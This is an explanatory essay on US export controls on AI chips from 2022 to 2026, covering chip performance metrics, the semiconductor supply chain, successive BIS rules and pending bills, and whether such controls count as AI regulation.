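# Export controls on AI chips and whether they count as AI regulation

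## AI chips, how they are made, and what an export control is

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Some writers conclude that the US already regulates AI heavily, because nobody can build a large AI model without such chips. Others answer that restricting chip sales does not count as regulating AI, because chips are not themselves AI.

*Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2025, leans toward counting the controls as AI regulation. It calls them "arguably the most important compute governance regulations put into effect to date", where compute means the computing power used to train or run an AI model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Haydn Belfield, who sees in the controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation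 regime", a comparison with the treaties on nuclear weapons. Neither description settles the dispute, because someone can agree that the controls govern compute and still deny that governing compute is regulating AI.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. The American company Nvidia first sold GPUs for video games. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) explains that the same ability to do many calculations at once is now used in AI data centres.

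A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. To train one, a developer starts with random weights, feeds in a batch of text and has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Software then calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the predictions, and applies it. This repeats with new batches through trillions of tokens. Almost all of the work is multiplying big tables of numbers, and the multiplications mostly don't depend on one another, so an AI chip can do many thousands at a time where an ordinary processor does a few.

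Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same multiplications as training but skips the correcting step. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text, while inference takes two operations per weight for each token read or written. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²), or roughly 10²⁵ operations. A thousand-token answer from that model takes about 4 × 10¹⁴, some 25 billion times fewer. But serving hundreds of millions of users takes enough computation that companies need large stocks of chips for inference too.

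Training a large model takes thousands of chips because a single chip would be far too slow. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. At this rate, one H100 would need about 800 years for the 10²⁵ operations, while ten thousand working together perfectly would need about a month. A single chip also has too little memory. At two bytes each, 200 billion weights fill 400 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so even running the model means splitting it over half a dozen chips. Training takes several times more memory. The chips also have to swap partial results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip. The first American rule took both speeds into account.

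Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip is rated to do per second by the H100's figure, so one Google TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance can differ from these ratings. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI was using about 1.7 million of them for research, training and inference together. An Amazon campus in Indiana that serves the AI company Anthropic held around 500,000.

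AI models are trained and run on the same hardware, so a government that stops a shipment of chips limits both uses. At the time of sale, the government cannot be sure which use the buyer intends.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, its American rival AMD, Google and Amazon all design AI chips but own no factories that make them. Google and Amazon design theirs largely for their own data centres. Nvidia leads by a wide margin, but its share depends on which chips are counted. The research firm Futurum puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at 95% and AMD's at about 4.5%, in figures cited by 郑 (2026) in *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Koh reports industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80% of high-end data-centre chips. Epoch AI's estimates from January 2026 put Nvidia at just over 60% of all AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying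 much of the rest. The 95% figure excludes Google's and Amazon's chips because they are not GPUs, but those chips also train AI models, so the 60% figure is a better guide to who can build AI.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates this business. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world foundry market at 75%, Samsung's at 6%, and that of SMIC, China's largest foundry, at 5%. These figures cover all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones and cars. TSMC's share for advanced AI chips is almost certainly higher, since Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on it.

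TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML also holds about 83% of the whole lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, and a current standard model costs roughly $180 million. A foundry without EUV can use older deep ultraviolet machines to print the same layer in several passes, which is how SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei. But at that size the older method takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV, and every extra step takes time and adds chances for error. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. American pressure began blocking such sales in 2019, three years before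 the chip rules.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked in layers and mounted right beside the processor so that weights reach it fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix of South Korea 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33%, and Micron of the United States 18%. These shares change quickly; SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier. The Chinese memory maker CXMT, which has grown to 10% of the broader market for working memory, does not appear among the high-bandwidth suppliers.

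Packaging plants join processor and memory, other firms build them into servers, and the servers go into data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting is normal in this industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. It also complicates export controls, because a customer can use a chip on another continent without it crossing a border.

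The supply chain has a few chokepoints, and the American controls were possible because nearly all of them lie in the United States or in countries friendly to it. The US is strong in chip design, design software and several kinds of factory equipment, but the leading foundry is in Taiwan, the EUV machines come from the Netherlands, and most of the high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea.

### Export controls and licences

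An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send a listed item to a given country or user, or for a given use. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. Other departments handle weapons and financial sanctions. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the bureau's present powers to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and groups its controls by what triggers them.

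Most export controls apply to products on a list. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a classification number. A seller looks up its product's number and checks whether exporting the product to a particular country requires a licence. Advanced AI chips have had their own entries since October 2022. The separate Entity List names companies and institutions that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Other rules depend on how the buyer intends to use the goods, or on the help that an American person or company gives.

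For example, an American company can send an ordinary laptop processor to a school in China without a licence, but it needs one to send the same processor to Huawei, which is on the Entity List. It needs a licence to send an H100 to any buyer in China. It also needs one to send an ordinary spare part to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, even if the part is on no control list. An American engineer needs a licence to work in that factory, even if none of its machines are American. This last kind of rule once applied mainly to weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 BIS extended it to advanced chipmaking in China, reasoning that such work could support weapons programmes. CSIS calls this extension novel.

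A licence requirement means that a sale can go ahead only if BIS approves it. The seller applies, and BIS weighs the item, the buyer, the destination and the intended use before approving, refusing or approving with conditions. For some combinations of these, BIS announces in advance how it is likely to decide. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses applications unless there is a special reason to approve them, which in practice comes close to a ban. BIS can also start approving sales while the formal requirement stays in place. How strict the controls are at any given time therefore depends on licensing policy as well as on the list.

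### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, and many go to their buyers without entering the United States. American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad can fall under American export controls if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant or machine that is itself such a product. BIS writes different versions of the rule for different goods, destinations and buyers.

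US export controls cover a very wide range of advanced chips, including chips made abroad, because chipmakers rely on American tools. Designers use software from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and foundries use machines from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. No American firm is a party to the sale, but TSMC may need a licence from the US government to deliver the chip because American tools helped to make it. If TSMC ignored the requirement, it would risk losing the equipment, software and customers it needs to run its business.

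In December 2024 BIS extended the rule further for chipmaking machines. The new version covers certain foreign-made machines if they contain any American-origin chip, and a chip counts as American if it was made with American machines. CSIS reads that definition as covering effectively every chip in the world.

CSIS found that no American ally has a real equivalent of this rule. Most allies built their export controls around international agreements on weapons. The main agreement for goods with both civilian and military uses, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adds items only by consensus among its members, which include Russia. A new entry can take up to three years, and the founding document forbids measures aimed at a single country. So to keep Dutch and Japanese machines out of China, the United States had to persuade the two governments to act on their own. In 2023, the Netherlands began to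 require licences for some advanced chipmaking equipment, and Japan did the same for 23 types.

### Rules on models

The term "AI regulation" more often refers to laws that put duties on those who develop, release or use AI models. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models. According to Ansari, heavier obligations apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer such services to the public responsible for the content the services produce, and require many of them to pass a security assessment.

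Chip controls bind the seller and apply before any model exists, while model rules bind the developer or provider, mostly once there is a model. A developer in California with 100,000 H100s can train whatever it likes as far as the chip controls are concerned, because it has exported nothing, but SB 53 requires it to explain how it handles the risks. A developer in Shanghai may be unable to buy the chips, however careful it is, and if BIS does license the sale, that doesn't oblige the developer to test its model or report an accident. The two kinds of rules still share a unit of measurement, since the EU identifies its most heavily regulated models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them, and AI chips do that arithmetic.

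## What the American chip rules control, from 2022 to 2026

Entry 3A090 on the BIS control list sets limits on a chip's speed and on its speed per square millimetre of silicon. A chip over the limits needs a licence to go to China, whoever designed it. BIS has rewritten the limits for processors only once, in 2023, but it has changed the list of destinations and its willingness to approve sales much more often. Its stated reasons have changed too.

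### How BIS measures a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number. Most AI chips do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so the product is about the same at either length. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a product of 15,824 (989 × 16), and about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a product of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). If the products differ, the chip's TPP is the highest one.

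The TPP calculation uses the chip's theoretical peak, which real training jobs don't reach. It excludes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 includes sparsity and lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, twice the figure that counts for TPP. Using the data sheet's number would give a TPP of almost 32,000.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with the newer "non-planar" transistors counts, but in practice every current AI chip has them. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4.

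Since November 2023, the entry has had two bands for processors:

- The upper band, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower band, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

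An exporter can send a lower-band chip to China without a licence if it notifies BIS 25 days ahead and BIS does not object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall under the entry only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the entry covers it.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below both bands. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 short of the lower band. A chip 2% faster would have fallen within that band. Nvidia kept the H100's large piece of silicon but disabled most of its arithmetic circuits, so the density is only 2.9, below the 3.2 limit.

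The H200 has the same processor as the H100, but it has more memory and can read it 43% faster. TPP doesn't measure memory, so both chips have a TPP of 15,824, more than three times the upper limit.

| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillions a second) | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
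| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The figures are for the versions Nvidia sells for large servers, and the A100's memory figure is for the 80-gigabyte model. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, each in response to a rule.

### October 2022 and October 2023

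Under the first rule, which BIS released on 7 October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. Its processing speed multiplied by bit length had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, exceeded the first threshold by 4% and met the second exactly. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for sales of covered chips to China.

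The same rule restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. BIS set the threshold for processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and set separate thresholds for working memory and flash storage. The rule also restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers and the help that Americans could give the factories.

BIS justified the controls by arguing that China was using advanced computing to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, and to carry out surveillance that abused human rights. The controls also apply to civilian buyers. American officials defended this by pointing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on the work of private companies. On that view, chips sold to a civilian company could still help the military.

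To comply with the link-speed limit, Nvidia introduced the A800 and then the H800, which had slower links than the chips they replaced but the same arithmetic speed. Chinese developers could still train large models on them. Training lost some time whenever the chips had to exchange results, but careful programming could recover part of it.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with the present bands, so the A800 and H800 then needed licences. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), the revision aimed to serve the 2022 rule's national security objectives more effectively and to respond to public comments. BIS added the density limit because, with a speed limit alone, a company could sell three small chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, and the buyer could join them to get 4,800. Small chips that fast have a high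 density, so the density limit catches them.

The revision also required licences for chip sales to more than 40 further countries, where BIS feared that middlemen would resell the chips, though it expected to approve sales to most of them. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5, which includes China). A companion rule added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that it extended the equipment controls beyond China and Macau to 21 other embargoed countries.

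Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was to keep China from getting chips that could fuel AI breakthroughs with military uses. The government's stated purpose therefore involved AI from early on, but the officials who wrote the first two rules did not say they wanted to make AI models safer or protect the people who use them.

### Machines and memory in December 2024

By 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted which chips China could buy, and it turned back to China's ability to make its own. A December 2024 rule added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the control list, and BIS put 140 more names on the Entity List, many of them Chinese makers of chip equipment. The rule also extended American jurisdiction to foreign-made machines containing even a single American chip. BIS wrote in its official abstract that the new foreign-product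 provisions were meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in the countries and companies of concern.

The rule also added high-bandwidth memory to the entry, as 3A090.c. BIS divides the memory's bandwidth by its area and requires a licence if the result is above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Each of the H100's five working stacks supplies about 670 gigabytes a second from somewhat over 100 square millimetres, which gives a figure between 5 and 6. All high-bandwidth memory in production at the time exceeded the limit.

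A Chinese company that designs a good processor, and perhaps gets SMIC to make it, still needs high-bandwidth memory to have an AI chip worth selling. The rule covers SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron, because the Korean companies also use American tools. It doesn't separately control memory stacks already packaged with a processor in a finished chip. BIS judges the finished chip by its TPP and density, which is why Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with 96 gigabytes of this memory.

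The rules on machines and memory apply earliest in the supply chain. A lithography machine that ASML delivers in 2025 may print chips for many years, and those chips may go into phones, cars or missiles as well as AI servers. High-bandwidth memory, by contrast, has few large uses apart from AI and scientific computing.

### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government used an is-informed letter, which lets BIS require a licence from one company for a named item without issuing a general rule. Entry 3A090 did not change, and the H20 remained below its limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

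Nvidia told investors in a filing that the government acted because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which TPP measures. This is a weakness in TPP because the H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but has faster memory. That makes it poorly suited to training, but it can still be good for running a finished model, because the chip has to read every weight from memory to produce each token.

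When a model with 70 billion one-byte weights serves a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights for each token. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so this takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, takes half a millisecond. The H100 does the arithmetic several times faster but needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights, so the H20 produces text about a fifth faster. A server that handles many users at once can reuse each weight for all of them, and the H100's faster arithmetic then gives it the advantage.

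In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences for the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology, and that the chip was well behind Nvidia's best. He also tied the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

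Within about three months, the US government stopped sales of the H20 as a military danger and then allowed sales of the same chip as a source of commercial influence. The two positions are consistent if officials thought the H20's military value was small enough to trade for that influence. But the reversal makes the stated purpose of the chip controls less clear after April 2025 than before.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

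President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence to sell the H200 to China, but for sales that meet the rule's conditions, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. It may still refuse an application.

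A chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits, at 15,824 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 (from about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second) and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell series, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000, so it remains subject to the presumption of denial. When Nvidia designed the H20, the rules limited computing performance but not memory bandwidth.

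Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any order from a customer in the United States, and won't take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the total TPP the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. It could not send China any units of a chip it didn't sell in the United States, such as the H800.

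Because the cap is a ratio, it grows whenever American sales grow. BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That goal limits China's computing power relative to America's but sets no absolute limit.

The sale also can't be for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter must describe the site's physical security and list the remote users it expects from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before each shipment to confirm that they are no faster than the application states.

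If the buyer is a cloud company that rents out its chips, the licence conditions also cover AI models trained on them. The exporter must verify that the company won't transfer the models' weights to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The company also may not give barred users, such as arms makers, remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. A chip export licence can therefore restrict who receives a model, possibly years later.

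The rule relaxes the policy only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company's application for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai can therefore get a case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. That presumption also still applies to shipments to China from third countries, including Taiwan, where TSMC makes the processors.

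This routing makes more sense given the 25% share for the US government that Trump announced in December. The export rule does not impose this payment, but a presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200 and MI325X, and exempted those for use in American data centres. A chip from Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it can go on to China, so it incurs the tariff. American law forbids BIS to charge for a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff was about the only way to collect the payment without an obvious legal problem.

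Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained the rule's purpose in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule's preamble also refers to national security, but the rule is meant to secure American leadership in AI. The number of chips shipped partly depended on Beijing, which discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

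### Chinese companies outside China

Sales to the Malaysian subsidiary in that example had required a licence since November 2023, but by 2026 some sellers seem to have been unsure of this. The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule had rewritten some of the older licensing text, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, a seller could wonder whether the older duties had lapsed too.

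BIS answered with guidance on 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the guidance confirmed the 2023 requirement for such subsidiaries was still fully in force. BIS presented this as a clarification of existing law and gave no new purpose for it.

The guidance was less strict about data centres that already had such chips. It let "bona fide operators" go on using and servicing them until further notice, but Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS neither defined the phrase nor gave a timetable. The guidance applied only to Chinese companies that received chips. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner, and the rental alone did not mean the seller needed a licence.

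### The data-centre rule of November 2026

BIS had long allowed such renting. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Under this reading, a company that lets a customer in Beijing use its processors over a network sends only the results to Beijing.

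The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), doesn't reverse that opinion. It requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

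The rule stretches the idea of a transfer a long way. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use, even though the chips don't move. For the data centre, that comes close to needing a licence to sell computing time. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old exemption for cloud services without, on its face, entirely overturning BIS's position.

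The threshold is 12 million units of TPP, summed over the chips that serve such customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share work over a network as though they were one site. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. At the 40% efficiency of a well-run training job, that many would take a little over a year to do 10²⁵ operations, the amount at which the EU's heavier obligations on models begin. A Chinese company can therefore do a fair amount of research on rented chips below the threshold, but it would struggle to train a leading model on them.

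Some cases show where the line falls:

- An exporter that sends 5,000 H200s to a data centre in Norway, knowing that a Chinese company will rent them all, needs a licence.
- If the Norwegian data centre bought the chips for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to the Chinese company, the data centre needs one, since 1,000 × 15,824 is nearly 16 million.
- If it rents out only 500, the total is about 8 million and nobody needs a licence under this provision.
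- A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside the rule altogether, because those chips have never left the United States.

The last case is the clearest sign that BIS still controls the movement of chips. If remote access counted as an export, a Chinese customer would need a licence to use chips in Virginia.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users of shopping sites and social networks. It reasoned that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the customer computes, which the TPP formula doesn't measure. To apply the exemption, a data centre has to know something about its customers' software as well as their ownership.

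A separate part of the rule requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, as long as the government receives monthly reports. This exemption covers only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but the data-centre provision still applies if it plans to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company.

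BIS also tightened its January 2025 check on foundries, which must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example through the designer's standing or a low transistor count. The check is meant to stop companies from ordering AI chips at TSMC under a false description. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country to which exports of such chips require a licence. BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document.

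News reports give different dates for the rule because it came out in stages. The press release is dated 15 November. BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 19 November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story of 16 November, reported that the rule took effect immediately. But the text makes the rule effective on publication, so it has been in force since 19 November.

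Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS can't take back chips already in Malaysia, but it can stop their owner from getting the next generation. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

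The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. (An executive order has told agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".) In the rule itself, BIS wrote more specifically that it wanted to undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It said such models might help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

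This brings the stated purpose closer to AI than it was in 2022. The listed harms would come from the models, and the government is trying to prevent them by keeping certain companies, still chosen by nationality, from building or running those models.

Politics probably affected the rule's timing. The rule followed a public quarrel over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late against the company. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

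### Three bills in Congress

The executive branch can reverse all the decisions described so far by itself, as it did with the H20. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress introduced bills that would write parts of the policy into law. As of mid-November 2026, none of the three most relevant bills had passed both chambers.

The Remote Access Security Act has advanced furthest. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it still needs Senate approval. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS could then require a licence for renting remote access to chips, wherever the chips are. Lawler said he wanted to close a loophole, and told Congress that the physical controls leave China able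 to "access our tech through the cloud". The November rule covers much of the same conduct by controlling the chips themselves, but a later administration could withdraw it, and a court might decide that BIS has interpreted the word "transfer" too broadly.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China before they take effect, much as it reviews large arms sales. Its sponsors introduced it after Trump's announcement on the H200, to keep powerful chips from the Chinese military. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. In its November report, the Associated Press listed a similar proposal among the bills senators were still pursuing.

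The MATCH Act would press allies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to Chinese chipmakers. The aim is to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from making sales that their American competitors have to refuse. That bill, too, was still before the Senate in November. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of the three bills that hasn't become law by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

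## What it means to call chips a precursor to AI

The American rules, and the bills in Congress that would extend them, apply to chips, memory and machines. These are precursors to AI, meaning inputs that must exist before anyone can build an AI system but are not AI systems themselves.

The word comes from chemistry, where it also has a legal meaning. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part "at any stage in the production" of a toxic chemical. A reaction uses up its reactants, and some of their atoms usually end up in the product. But an H100 chip that has trained one model can train another the next day, or run the first one. Its nearest equivalent in a chemical plant is the reaction vessel. Calling a chip a precursor therefore stretches the term, though perhaps not by much, since laws on weapons and drugs cover equipment as well as ingredients.

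### Components, dual-use goods and proxies

A component is part of the finished thing, as an engine is part of a car. Whether a chip is a component of AI depends on what "AI" means. A model is a file of weights and contains no chips, but a running chatbot consists of weights, software and the chips that do the arithmetic. So the claim that chips are not AI is easier to defend when discussing how a model is made than how it is run. An input can also be both a precursor and a component. Some chemical weapons keep two chemicals apart and then mix them to form the poison, and the Chemical Weapons Convention classes the more important of the two as a precursor even when it is already inside the shell.

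A dual-use good has both civilian and military uses, while a precursor is something used to make another product. AI chips are both. A finished AI model can also be dual-use, but it is the product rather than a precursor.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is a proxy for how capable, and so how risky, a model may be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt very large training runs. It acknowledges that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk, but favors it over tests of finished models because those tests come late and can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

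Training compute can be a poor proxy for a model's capability even if chips are a precursor to AI. Suppose a developer matches a leading model with a tenth of the training compute. A regulatory threshold set between the two amounts would treat equally capable models differently, but both developers still needed chips. A government can also use compute as a proxy without controlling any hardware, by asking developers to report how much they used.

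### How nuclear, chemical and drug law treat inputs

Uranium leaves the mine as ore, and a mill turns it into a concentrate called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then raise the share of the useful isotope, a little for power stations or a lot for bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reprinted by the International Peace Institute (2010), forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections, on all such material in their peaceful nuclear work. Exporters may supply these members with the material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make it, only if safeguards apply. A conference paper published by the United Nations (2000) describes this export clause as vital to keeping nuclear trade peaceful.

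*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares making chips and training models with mining and enriching uranium. Both processes are slow and expensive, a government could monitor both, and the output of each can be safe or dangerous. The paper also notes that the comparison is imperfect, because a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Data passes through a chip as uranium passes through a centrifuge. This difference does not weaken the comparison much, since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers enrichment equipment as well as material.

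The more serious mismatch is that a model's weights are a finished product and a bomb design is not. Someone who obtains a design still needs the uranium, and in practice designs alone have often not been enough. Someone who obtains the weights can skip training and run the model on far fewer chips. Chip controls therefore do little about a model that its developer has already released, and Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel.

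*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that it is harder to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that the analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it is worth knowing why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That is a good reason to study the comparison, but not a reason to put chips in the same legal category as fissile material.

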